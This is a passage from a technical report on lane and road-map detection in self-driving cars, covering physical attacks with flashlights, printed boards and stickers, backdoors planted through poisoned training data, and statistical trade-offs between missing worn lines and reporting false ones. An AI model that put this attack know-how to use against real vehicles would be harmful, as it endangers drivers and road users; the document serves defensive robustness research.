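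Even without an attacker, these networks tend to replace a turn with a straight edge that mirrors the other side of the road. Lou and colleagues picked 100 symmetric scenes, where both sides of the road had a similar shape, and 100 asymmetric scenes, where one side ran straight and the other turned away, as at a fork. MapTR, the network they studied most, drew 31 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric according to their table, or 35 according to their text. A second network, VectorMapNet, made this error in 60 scenes. The opposite error was rarer, occurring in 19 scenes for MapTR and 7 for VectorMapNet.

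The design of the networks helps to explain this. When MapTR estimates one edge, it also uses its estimates of the other edges and of earlier points along the same one. A clear left-hand edge therefore helps it place a right-hand edge that the camera sees poorly. Lane detectors use context in much the same way to fill in worn lines. On most roads the two sides match, so the estimate is correct.

Probability theory shows why the same habit can also suppress a real edge. For a network that weighed its evidence perfectly, the odds of a turn would be

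$$\frac{P(\text{turn}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{straight}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{turn})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{straight})}\times\frac{P(\text{turn})}{P(\text{straight})}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the picture, and the second is the prior odds of a turn, which the network learns from its training data. Lou and colleagues classed 2,471 of the 10,305 training frames as asymmetric. If we assume for simplicity that all of these show turns and the rest show straight roads, the prior odds of a turn are about 1 to 3.2. Suppose a clear picture is ten times as likely with a turn as without one. The odds are then about 3 to 1 in favour of a turn, and the network should report it. If something hides the turn, the picture is equally likely with or without one, so the first factor falls to 1 and only the prior odds affect the result. The network then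 reports a straight edge, as it would, correctly, on a straight road with a hidden edge.

MapTR doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, and the numbers are only an illustration. But the formula shows that filling in and suppressing can be the same operation, which is correct or incorrect depending on what is behind the obstruction. At a fork, this operation makes the network both miss the real edge and report a false one.

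An attacker therefore only has to hide the right spot. Lou and colleagues did this with a printed board or with a bright flashlight at the roadside that dazzles the cameras. They aimed either to straighten a turn or to make the edge appear to turn too early.

They first simulated both attacks on 100 asymmetric scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and let a route planner use the resulting maps. Without interference, the planner failed to reach at least one of its goals in 27 percent of scenes. Straightening raised this to 44 percent with either method. A randomly placed flashlight raised it to 34 percent, so part of the increase came from obstruction alone and the rest from aiming at the turn. Early turns raised the share of scenes in which the planner crossed a real road edge from 10 percent to 27 percent with the flashlight and 21 percent with the board.

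The researchers then drove a test car through eight real scenes on closed roads:

| Goal | No attack | Flashlight | Printed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the turn | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Make the edge turn early | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The researchers fed the pictures to MapTR afterwards, so the numbers measure map errors, not steering errors. In another test, with no attacker involved, a passing car briefly blocked the view of the turn, and this alone caused the straightening error and produced a false edge.

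In this study, with the same network and the same places, making the road appear straight was much easier than making it appear to turn early. The straightened road mirrored a nearby edge that the cameras could see well. The early turn had to be based on edges beyond the real turn, which, as Lou and colleagues point out, were further away and gave weaker cues. Perhaps an attack's success depends less on whether it adds or removes something than on how well the false result fits what the network would normally predict. That would be consistent with the Tesla junction too, where a few marks in a row looked like the continuation of a line that the car had just been following.

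MapTR was also more confident when it was wrong in this way. The researchers ran it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its answers varied. This uncertainty was 0.178 when it drew an asymmetric scene as symmetric and 0.464 when its drawing was asymmetric. Discarding uncertain edges would therefore tend to remove the correct turns first.

As a defence, Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on the 2,471 asymmetric frames. On asymmetric scenes, this improved the accuracy of road edges by 5.2 percent without an attack. Under attack, it reduced the rate of unreachable goals by up to 11 percent and the rate of unsafe paths by up to 3 percent. These figures do not show whether the retrained network became worse at filling in hidden edges on ordinary straight roads.

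### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can teach a detector almost any error. In a *backdoor* attack, the detector works normally until a particular object, the trigger, comes into view. Han, Xu and colleagues used traffic cones as the trigger and taught four detectors to predict lanes that pointed in the wrong direction (*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2022). They altered at most 100 pictures, less than 3 percent of the training set. The cones then rotated the predicted direction of travel by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, depending on the detector. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle turned left instead of right and hit trees.

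In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues used more natural-looking triggers, such as a patch of mud, and altered 10 percent of the training pictures. They trained detectors to remove all lines, shift them sideways or rotate them. Removal had the highest success rate in six of eight combinations of detector and dataset. In 100 pictures taken on closed roads with real cones, the sideways shift worked 57 percent of the time.

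Hiding lines was usually the easiest goal here, which seems to reverse the Tesla pattern, but these detectors had learned from false labels that lines vanish when the trigger appears. Their errors show how well a network can memorise a rule, but they are little evidence of whether a detector trained on correct labels must give up one kind of robustness to gain the other. Liao and colleagues also didn't try to teach a detector to add lines.

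### Direction and success

| Attack | Effect on the output | Target and setting | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected lines | Adds lines | Tesla Model S, on a road at night | Car misled | Succeeded |
| Two shadow stripes | Adds lines, and real ones can drop out | OpenPilot, simulated driving | Car leaves its intended path | 93% with the longest stripes |
| Two shadow stripes | Adds lines, and real ones can drop out | OpenPilot in a Honda Civic, closed site | Car leaves its lane | Succeeded in the run described |
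| Dirty-road patch | Bends lines | OpenPilot, recorded drives with simulated motion | Car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds | At least 97.5% |
| Road straightening | Removes a turn and adds a straight edge | MapTR, pictures from real roads | Turn missing from the map | 8 of 8 (flashlight), 7 of 8 (board) |
| Early turn | Bends an edge | MapTR, pictures from real roads | Edge turns too soon or is missing | 3 of 8 (flashlight), 2 of 8 (board) |
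| Cone backdoor | Bends lines | Four poisoned detectors, altered pictures | Average change of direction | 18.5 to 25.7 degrees |
| Mud backdoor | Removes lines | Four poisoned detectors, CULane pictures | Share of lines that disappear | 66 to 82% |
| Mud backdoor | Shifts lines | Four poisoned detectors, CULane pictures | Share of points near the attacker's target | 68 to 77% |

The attacks can't be ranked by the last column, because the percentages for the dirty-road patch and the simulated shadow stripes are shares of drives, while those for the mud backdoor are shares of lines or points in single pictures. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* notes that a high rate in pictures may mean little on the road. Han and colleagues reported angles because two attacks with the same share of wrong points can have very different effects on the car. Even within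 one study, by Lou and colleagues, an attack that reduced road-edge accuracy slightly more led to fewer unsafe paths.

The attackers also had different advantages. Sato and colleagues knew everything about their target, whereas the flashlight attack needed only the network's output. Lou and colleagues chose scenes where they knew the network was weak. The success rates start from different baselines too. MapTR straightened one of the eight turns without any attack, and a line that a poisoned detector would have missed anyway presumably counts as a success for the mud backdoor.

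Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems, but none of these studies compares adding a line with hiding one in the same detector, whose training was not tampered with.

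## When the two kinds of robustness must conflict

Statistics can show, without a direct experiment, when a detector must get worse at finding worn lines to get better at rejecting false ones.

### One score and two kinds of error

Suppose a detector gives each candidate line a single score and reports every candidate that scores above the decision threshold. Some candidates are worn lane lines, and others are stripes that don't mark a lane, such as tar seams or an attacker's stickers. For illustration, suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1.5 for worn lines and 0 for the other stripes.

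With a threshold $t$ and a distance $d$ between the two averages, the error rates are

$$P_{\text{missed}}=\Phi(t-d)\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-\Phi(t)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Average score of worn lines | Threshold | Worn lines missed | Other stripes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 40.1% | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 10.6% | 40.1% |
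| 3.0 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25 more than halves the share of missed lines, but the detector then reports 40.1 percent of the other stripes. The first three rows are points on one ROC curve. Combining the two formulas gives an equation for the whole curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(P_{\text{missed}})+\Phi^{-1}(P_{\text{false}})=-d$$

The threshold no longer appears in it. For a fixed $d$, a detector can reduce one error only by increasing the other. For two bell curves of equal width, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, implies that no other rule based on the same score can perform better than a simple threshold.

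The last row shows the effect of adding a second cue, such as the position of the curb. If this raises the average for worn lines to 3, both error rates fall to 6.7 percent. When two cues err independently, their combined distance is $\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}$, so to reach 3 the curb alone would need a distance of 2.6, much more than the paint's 1.5. A second cue only as good as the paint would give a combined distance of 2.12 and error rates of 14.4 percent. Cues that fail together, such as two lines worn down by the same traffic, help even less.

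Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, measured both effects in a related task. They trained networks to compare a camera image with a stored map and decide whether the road had changed since it was mapped. One network recognised 60 percent of the changed scenes and 77 percent of the unchanged ones. When they also gave it a version of the image with the road, markings and crosswalks labelled, both rates rose, to 67 and 78 percent.

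They then randomly blanked out some of the inputs during training. In the best variant the rates became 72 and 74 percent, which the paper counts as a gain because the average went up by a point. But the equation above gives a $d$ of 1.21 without the blanking and 1.23 with it, so the new training mostly moved the network along its old ROC curve. Another of their networks, which processed map and picture separately and combined them only at the end, was right on 86 percent of unchanged scenes but recognised only 13 percent of the changed ones. It usually answered "no change", and its $d$ of about zero means it had learned almost nothing.

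The same calculation would work for a lane detector or for a lane verification step, for which researchers have also measured ROC curves. It requires both error rates. If a study reports only that a detector misses fewer lines on worn roads, readers can't tell whether the detector is better or just has a lower threshold.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

Where on the curve a detector should sit depends on how much each error costs and how common real lines are among the candidates. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are real lines, $C_M$ the cost of a missed line and $C_F$ the cost of a false one. The average cost per candidate is

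$$\pi\,C_M\,P_{\text{missed}}+(1-\pi)\,C_F\,P_{\text{false}}$$

To keep this as low as possible, the detector should report a candidate with score $s$ only if

$$\frac{p(s\mid\text{lane line})}{p(s\mid\text{other stripe})}>\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}$$

The left side is the strength of the evidence, and the right side is how strong it needs to be. For the two bell curves, this rule gives the threshold

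$$t^*=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}$$

If half the candidates are real and both errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies midway between the averages, at 0.75. If a false line is three times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold rises to 1.48. The detector then reports only 6.9 percent of the other stripes but misses 49.3 percent of the worn lines. If a missed line is three times as harmful as a false one, the two percentages swap.

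With the further cue, the same threefold weight on false reports moves the threshold only from 1.5 to 1.87, and the detector misses 12.8 percent of worn lines and reports 3.1 percent of other stripes as lane lines. A detector with good information can therefore protect against the more serious error without giving up much protection against the other.

Some networks output a probability instead of a unitless score. They should report a line if its probability exceeds $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$. The common threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only when both errors are equally harmful and the probabilities are accurate on the road where the car is driving. A network trained on roads with few stray stripes will tend to assign candidate lines probabilities that are too high on a road with many.

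### When an attacker picks the stripe

Tar seams and shadows fall where they fall, but an attacker can try out many stripes on a copy of the detector and lay down the one that scores highest. If the scores of $n$ stripes are independent, the chance that the best one passes the threshold is

$$P_{\text{false}}=1-\Phi(t)^n$$

With the threshold at 0.75, a single random stripe passes 22.7 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of ten random stripes passes 92.3 percent of the time. That highest score averages 1.54, slightly more than a typical worn line scores. To bring the pass rate for the highest-scoring stripe down to 22.7 percent, engineers would have to raise the threshold to 1.95, and the detector would then miss 67.5 percent of worn lines.

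The better detector, with a distance of 3, is also vulnerable to repeated tries. At its threshold of 1.5, at least one of ten stripes passes about half the time, and at least one of a hundred passes 99.9 percent of the time. A guided search like Jing and colleagues' particle swarm should need fewer tries than the random guessing assumed here. But the formula overstates the attacker's chances when the stripes are similar, because similar stripes get similar scores, so ten variants of one sticker count for fewer than ten independent tries.

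So a ROC curve measured on ordinary roads says little about an attack. Searching for the best stripe shifts the distribution for false lines to the right while worn lines stay where they were. The attacker's success then depends on the highest score that any permitted stripe can reach. A bell curve has no upper limit, so in this model the attacker always wins eventually, but a real detector might give no inconspicuous stripe a high score. If $F$ is the set of fabricated markings the attacker may use and $E$ the set of erasures the detector should withstand, both attacks fail at some threshold $t$ if

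$$\max_{a\in F} s(a)\;<\;t\;<\;\min_{b\in E} s(b)$$

where $s(a)$ is the score of the false line that marking $a$ produces and $s(b)$ the score of the real line after erasure $b$. No amount of searching helps an attacker against such a detector. If the two ranges overlap, some erasure or some fabrication succeeds at every threshold. Enlarging either set makes an overlap more likely.

### Reacting too much and reacting too little

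A better-known argument for a trade-off comes from research on classifying pictures. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways for a network to fail when someone alters a picture slightly:

- In a *sensitivity-based* adversarial example, the correct label stays the same but the network's answer changes.
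- In an *invariance-based* adversarial example, the correct label changes but the network's answer stays the same.

Adversarial training guards against the first failure. It requires the network to keep its answer for every change up to a certain size, $\varepsilon$. This makes sense only if no change of that size alters the correct label. For a picture $x$, the smallest change that does alter it has the size

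$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : x+\Delta \text{ has a different correct label}\}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than this, training leaves out some larger but harmless changes, and the network may still react to them. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, training rewards the old answer for at least one picture that now shows something else, and a network that gives that answer is wrong. This happens because the usual measures of size, such as the largest change to any pixel, don't match what people see. By some of these measures, barely visible noise over a whole picture can be larger than the few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5.

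Only the second half of this argument implies that the network *must* fail. A perfect classifier would make neither error, so the conflict comes from the training rule, not the task. Choosing a better measure of size would not easily remove it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure under which same-label pictures were always closer than different-label ones would already solve the classification task, because one could give every new picture the label of its nearest known example.

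They tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each of 100 pictures, a program looked for a similarly shaped picture of a different digit and changed the first picture to look more like it. Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded in 55 of the 100 cases, changing an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in those cases. When it could instead change every pixel, by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, it succeeded in 21 cases.

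The researchers showed these 21 pictures to several networks. They also ran the usual test, in which an attacker changes pixels by up to 0.3 and the original label still counts as correct:

| Network | Correct in the usual attack test | Correct when people see a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% |
| ABS, a design meant to be robust | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of it | 77% | 0% |
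| Adversarial training, each pixel limited to 0.3 | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, total change limited | 1% | 5% |

The two networks that best resisted ordinary attacks got none of the changed digits right. But 33 percent of 21 pictures is only seven, and the network in the last row did badly on both tests, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off. Its training had targeted a different kind of change.

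As the training limit rose from 0 to 0.4 across a series of networks, the networks agreed less and less with people about the changed digits. The harm appeared before the benefit, since a network trained with a limit of 0.2 already did worse on the changed digits than an ordinarily trained one, but was right only 6 percent of the time against attacks of size 0.3.

Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness didn't make a network agree with people. Other researchers had proved that their network was right on at least 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 pictures that the program made within this limit, the network kept its original answer 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On pictures that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats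 the original label as right even when people now see another digit.

### Features that are too robust

It seems odd that a network can ignore such large changes and still do well on its test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model. The true class $z$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the network sees several features:

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2}\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1k\right)\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

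There are also many weak features, each faintly related to $z$. The sign of $x_1$ defines the correct answer. In the real world, $k is large and $x_2$ is nearly useless. At $k=100$, it agrees with $z$ 50.5 percent of the time. Datasets are tidier, so the model represents them with a $k$ only slightly above 1. At $k=1.1$, $x_2$ agrees with $z$ 95.5 percent of the time.

The researchers prove that, after training on such tidy data, the classifier with the best average accuracy also relies on the weak features, so an attacker can fool it with tiny changes to all of them at once. They also prove that a classifier that uses only $x_2$ is nearly as accurate, and that no change smaller than 1 can affect it, because $x_2$ is always $+1$ or $-1$. But any change larger than 0.5 can flip $x_1$, and with it the correct answer. The second classifier's answer stays the same and is therefore wrong, even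 though it passes every test of robustness on the tidy data.

In lane detection, the usual position of the lines could serve as $x_2$. A car in its lane almost always has one line to its left and one to its right, at about the same places in the image. A detector that reported lines there regardless of the paint would withstand both erasure and stickers, and would score well on most test frames. However, it would report the wrong lines wherever the lane narrowed, split or moved.

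The model also suggests a remedy when engineers know that a feature is irrelevant. They can vary it at random in the training data so that the network can't rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting images of digits, and the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to lane detection. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had reached this degree of robustness. Their limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that Xu and colleagues allowed in their attack on lane detectors, so it isn't clear that any lane detector resists change strongly enough to show the effect. But Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem in any images with small objects, which a small total change can hide, and a distant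 lane line covers very few pixels.

### Erased, fabricated and repainted lines

Tramèr and colleagues' trade-off does not prove that a detector must choose between coping with missing markings and ignoring fabricated ones. The comparison below shows this by applying their definitions to roads. This extension is original to this report and is not a finding of any of the papers.

| Change to the road | Lane boundary | Correct output | Detector that follows the paint | Detector that ignores changes in paint |
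|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone erases a line | Stays | The same line as before | Missed line | Correct |
| Someone fabricates a line | Stays | No new line | False line | Correct |
| The road authority repaints the lanes | Moves | The new line only | Correct | Missed line and false line |

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires, in its definition of an adversarial change, that the correct label stay the same. Erasure and fabrication both meet this condition, and an error in response to either is a sensitivity error. A detector could therefore resist both without contradiction. Lawful repainting doesn't meet the condition, because it changes where the lane is. The trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe is thus between resisting erasure and fabrication and responding correctly to repainting. It gives no reason to think that resisting erasure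 makes it harder to resist fabrication, or the reverse.

However, a detector can ignore a change in the markings only if it has information besides the current paint. A network that processes one image at a time cannot compare the road before and after a change. It needs the curb, the traffic, earlier frames or a map to work out whether the road should have a stripe.

Most of these sources describe the road as it was, or as roads usually are, so they're least reliable just after repainting. Physical structure is the exception. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mind the map!* that road edges often coincide with something solid, such as a sidewalk, whereas roadworks fairly commonly displace lane dividers and crossings. A curb can help reject a sticker near the edge of the road, but it doesn't show whether the road between the curbs now has two lanes instead of three.

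Lambert and Hays collected examples of this kind, including a road that went from three lanes to two. They want their networks to ignore faded or hidden markings, since the lanes haven't moved, but to notice real changes. In one scene that shows how hard this can be, faint dark strips remained where a crew had removed the old lines. A detector trained to pick up the last traces of worn lines might well report these strips, producing a false line without any attacker.

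Permanent changes of this sort are rare. In six American cities, lanes or crosswalks changed within five months in between 0.7 and 7 of every 1,000 map squares, each 30 metres wide. These figures cover city streets and exclude temporary changes from construction, which are much more frequent. The researchers estimated the probability of meeting a changed square at any given time to be about 1 in 18,000.

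Under the cost rule, with a probability that low and both errors equally harmful, a detector with an accurate old map should accept a new layout only if the picture is about 18,000 times as likely on a changed road as on an unchanged one. It would ignore nearly every sticker, but also some real changes. If overlooking a real change is far more harmful than a false alarm, the detector needs proportionally less evidence.

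### Networks that trust an old map

The detector that ignores changes in paint closely resembles networks that draw a map from the car's sensors, starting from an older map. These networks aren't lane detectors, and some of the changes studied involve curbs or new roads instead of paint, but they show what happens when a network relies on something other than the current view.

Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, collected 1,240 scenes where the road had changed between 2020 and 2023. They gave each network the 2020 map and the 2023 sensor data. A network trained only with accurate maps copied the old one, but still reached a mean average precision of 0.824 out of 1 because most of the lines in each scene hadn't changed. (Mean average precision, like F1, combines false and missed elements in one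 number.) The network had learned to rely on the map, a feature much like $x_2$ that was almost always right in training and unaffected by anything on the road.

The researchers then altered the maps at random during training so that the network could no longer rely on copying them. This raised the score to 0.857, and to 0.865 in the best version. In the example scenes, the network corrected the map for small changes, such as a new driveway, but followed the old map where the road had a new median or a whole new section. When each map element had a 60 percent chance of removal in training, the score fell slightly to 0.831. At 80 percent it dropped to 0.607, so removing more of the map did not shift the network's reliance smoothly from map to sensors.

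Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, scored changed and unchanged parts of the road separately. One of their networks scored 79.0 out of 100 on unchanged elements and 14.7 on changed ones. The test was strict, because an element counted only if the network also recognised whether it had changed. The overall score of 77.5 does not reveal the failure on changed elements. Wild and colleagues describe noticing changes and preserving what hasn't changed as competing aims.

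That competition depends partly on training. *NavMapFusion* (2025) reports that a network guided by an ordinary navigation map sometimes left out parts of the road that its sensors could see but the map lacked. When more than 70 percent of the map was missing, the network did worse than with no map. Training with 10 percent of the map lines removed at random made it more robust to incomplete maps and kept it competitive with complete ones. Removing more lines produced a trade-off, as 20 percent worked better when the map was complete and 30 percent was steadier when much of it was missing. Evidently the original network could be made more robust to missing map lines without losing much performance on complete maps, and the researchers had to trade one for the other only after that first improvement.

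A model can also benefit from a cue without relying on it heavily. *D2HDMap* (2026) uses drivelines, which are vehicle paths that aren't visible on the road surface. In one test, removing them at the end lowered mean average precision by only 1.6 points. An attacker with stickers can't alter a stored driveline, but after lawful repainting the driveline may still follow the old lane.

### Unavoidable conflicts and avoidable ones

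A general inequality separates conflicts that no training can remove from those that better training might. Let $R$ be the distribution of everything the detector receives when a candidate is a real line, and $F$ the distribution when it isn't. For any detector,

$$P_{\text{missed}}+P_{\text{false}}\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(R,F)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the model with averages of 0 and 1.5, the right side is 45.3 percent, and the threshold of 0.75 gives exactly that value.

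The conflict is unavoidable if the same input can come from two different roads. If an attacker lays an exact copy of a worn line where a real one could plausibly be, the distance falls to 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 100 percent. The same happens if someone removes every trace of the line between two lanes, so that the road looks like a single wide lane. More training data doesn't help in these cases. The detector needs another input, such as earlier frames, a map or a different sensor, and the attacker must not be able to tamper with that input. If the detector can't tell a road crew's work from an attacker's, the same conflict arises between accepting repainted lines and rejecting fabricated ones.

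If the inputs differ but the scores overlap, the problem is in the data or the model. The training set may contain many broken lines but few misleading stripes, so the network never has to learn to tell them apart. The design may discard useful information, as when Lambert and Hays combined the map and the image too late. Or training may require the same output despite image changes so large that they include real changes to the lanes. In all these cases both errors could fall together, but experiments are needed to show whether training on erasures and fabrications at once achieves this.

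The Tesla error at the junction was probably avoidable. A person looking at the same camera frame would have seen a crossing with a few small marks on the ground, so the picture very likely contained enough information to reject the false line. The hidden turns that misled MapTR are a harder case, because the pictures may not contain enough information to tell a bend from a straight road.

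## Training detectors to infer lines that are worn or hidden

Engineers can train a detector to report worn or hidden lines by drawing those lines into the training labels, building a network that uses evidence from elsewhere in the picture, or hiding parts of the pictures during training. These methods all give the network something to rely on besides paint, but they could also lead it to report a line where the road has none. On Pan and colleagues' CULane dataset, detectors have improved a lot since 2017 both on roads without visible lines and at crossroads, where every reported line is false. Among the best recent detectors, though, those that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

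### Labels that continue where the paint stops

According to Pan and colleagues, older datasets left lines unlabelled if cars hid them or traffic had worn them away. With such labels, a network is penalised for reporting a hidden line, even in the right place. CULane's labels include these lines, so a network is penalised for missing them.

Where paint is worn or hidden, a network trained on these labels can use anything that helps predict where the annotators drew a line, such as the curb, the other lines, the traffic, or the usual position of lines in the image. A network that relies on these cues may predict a false line where the surroundings look like an ordinary marked road but the lanes are different or absent. The labels are also partly guesses. Honda and Uchida consider CULane's frames without visible markings prone to inconsistent labels, which limits how well any detector can score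 on those frames.

The way researchers weight errors matters as well. Lane lines cover few pixels, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the loss on background pixels by 0.4 to stop the background from dominating. Suppose a pixel belongs to a line with probability $p$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the output $q$ that minimises the weighted loss is

$$q=\frac{p}{p+0.4\,(1-p)}$$

This reaches 0.5 at $p=0.29$, so the network scores "line" above background for many pixels that are more likely to be background. A separate small network then predicts from the whole map whether each line exists, and may correct for this bias. But the weighting alone biases the map towards false lines, whatever the training pictures contain.

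### Passing evidence along the image

SCNN, the design that Pan and colleagues published with CULane, works through the network's internal picture of the scene row by row. In simplified form, it updates row $j$ as follows:

$$X'_j = X_j + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(K * X'_{j-1}\big)$$

Here $X_j$ holds the features of row $j$, and $X'_{j-1}$ holds the updated features of the row above. $K$ is a learned filter that covers nine neighbouring columns, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row receives information from all the rows above it before passing information down, so a clear stretch of line at the top can influence the bottom. The network then repeats the process upwards, to the right and to the left.

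The detector therefore infers the missing paint from the visible parts of the line and anything else in the picture that runs along with it. With a narrower filter, the downward pass alone raised F1 from 63.2 to 68.6 percent. Adding the upward pass raised it to 69.4 percent, and adding the sideways passes raised it to 70.4 percent. An ordinary extra layer in the same place reached only 64.0 percent.

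The same mechanism could extend a line past its actual end. Pan and colleagues saw something similar when they used SCNN to label whole street scenes. The car's own bonnet was visible at the bottom of each picture, but training ignored that area, so mislabelling it was not penalised. The network labelled the bonnet erratically without SCNN but labelled it as road with SCNN, because information from the road above had spread into it. A network presumably needs examples of lines that end to learn where a line should stop.

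### Judging a line as a whole

*CLRNet* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that scores whole lines instead of pixels. It starts with a set of candidate lines and collects features at 36 points along each. It first places the lines roughly, using coarse features that respond to whole objects, and then corrects their positions with finer features.

For a line that a car or glare hides, the features along the candidate may contain no trace of paint. CLRNet therefore compares each candidate with 250 places spread over the whole picture:

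$$w=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x^{T}F}{\sqrt{C}}\right)\qquad x_{\text{new}}=x+F\,w^{T}$$

The vector $x$ summarises the candidate in $C=64$ numbers, and $F$ contains the features of the 250 places. The weights $w$ add up to 1 and are largest for the places whose features best match the candidate's. The network adds the weighted average of the places' features to the candidate's own features before scoring the candidate. This step raised F1 on CULane from 78.91 to 79.58 percent in the smallest version of the detector.

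Context can also help detectors reject false lines. Zheng and colleagues show a case where a detector using only fine features mistakes another long white road mark for a lane line, because the two look the same up close. A version that placed lines using only the finest features had an F1 score of 77.82 percent, compared with 78.27 percent for one that used only the coarsest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the finest features cause false detections, but the lower F1 score could also come from more missed lines.

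A whole-line detector is most likely to falsely detect a line where one would fit the layout of the road and only the paint is missing, so a few stickers there could be enough to cause the error. By the same logic, stickers that don't fit the layout should affect it less than they would a detector that processes each spot separately. The F1 scores can't confirm either prediction.

### Practising on hidden patches

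Li and Dong (2023), in *Robust Lane Detection through Self Pre-training with Masked Sequential Autoencoders*, trained the network to fill in missing parts of images before using any lane labels. They divided each of five consecutive frames into 128 patches, blanked out half of the patches at random and trained the network to reconstruct the last frame in full. They then replaced its output layer, kept the other weights and trained it on complete frames with lane labels.

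During this training, the network infers the hidden paint from the visible patches and the earlier frames. Training scores the reconstruction by its squared difference in brightness from the original image, so the best guess is the average of everything that could be under the patch. If a line continues under such a patch in eight cases out of ten, the best guess is a stripe with 80 percent of the paint's contrast, and the network will draw it in the other two cases too. If this tendency survived the later training, the detector would report lines that don't exist.

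The measured results don't show this. Li and Dong report precision and recall separately for two networks, with and without pre-training. They also tried PolyLoss, a different loss for the later training on lane labels. On ordinary scenes the results were:

| Network | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SCNN layers | No pre-training | 0.857 | 0.958 | 0.904 |
| Without SCNN layers | Pre-training | 0.882 | 0.940 | 0.910 |
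| Without SCNN layers | Pre-training and PolyLoss | 0.921 | 0.909 | 0.915 |
| With SCNN layers | No pre-training | 0.889 | 0.950 | 0.918 |
| With SCNN layers | Pre-training | 0.891 | 0.952 | 0.921 |
| With SCNN layers | Pre-training and PolyLoss | 0.929 | 0.915 | 0.922 |

Pre-training made the network without SCNN layers more cautious, though one would expect practice at filling gaps to make it less so, and it hardly changed the other network. PolyLoss had a larger effect. In the network with SCNN layers, it raised precision by 0.038 and lowered recall by 0.037. It mostly exchanged false detections for missed ones, which looks much like the effect of a higher decision threshold.

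In difficult scenes, pre-training raised the precision of the network with SCNN layers from 0.778 to 0.800 and its F1 from 0.702 to 0.733. These figures imply that recall also rose, from about 0.64 to 0.68, so false detections and missed lane pixels both became less common. But in the network without SCNN layers, F1 fell from 0.714 to 0.654. Li and Dong attribute such losses to stricter networks, which reject more real lane pixels.

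These figures are calculated over pixels rather than lines, and the detected lines also became thinner, which can raise precision without removing any false lines. The scenes most relevant to missing markings, those with dirt and covered lines, remained very hard. Li and Dong tried blanking out 25, 50 and 75 percent of the patches, and none of these versions exceeded an F1 of 0.36 on those scenes. The comparison between the three percentages is also doubtful, because the loss may have differed as well. On ordinary scenes, the results for 50 percent are identical to those of the network trained without PolyLoss, while the results for 25 and 75 percent closely resemble those with PolyLoss.

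### Erasing parts of the training pictures

A simpler method is to hide parts of the pictures while the network learns its actual task. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) fills a random rectangle in each picture with random values and leaves the label unchanged. It reports gains in classifying pictures, detecting objects and recognising people across cameras. *Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2022) describes several variants. Cutout blanks out squares, Hide-and-Seek hides random patches so that the network has to use other clues, and GridMask removes evenly spaced squares. Zhang and colleagues tested cutout on lane detectors, and the next section covers their results because they concern misleading marks.

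In lane detection, a random rectangle mostly covers road, sky or buildings, and seldom hides much of a line. Engineers could cover the lines on purpose, but if they covered only lines, the network could learn to report a line wherever it saw a cover, much as the poisoned detectors learned to react to a traffic cone. Covering bare road equally often, with labels that show no line there, would remove this shortcut. The network would then have to use the surroundings to decide whether a cover hides a line.

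Even with balanced covers, a rectangle can hide every clue to a line that is still in the label. The network can then lower its loss on that line only by learning where lines usually are, which misleads it on unusual roads.

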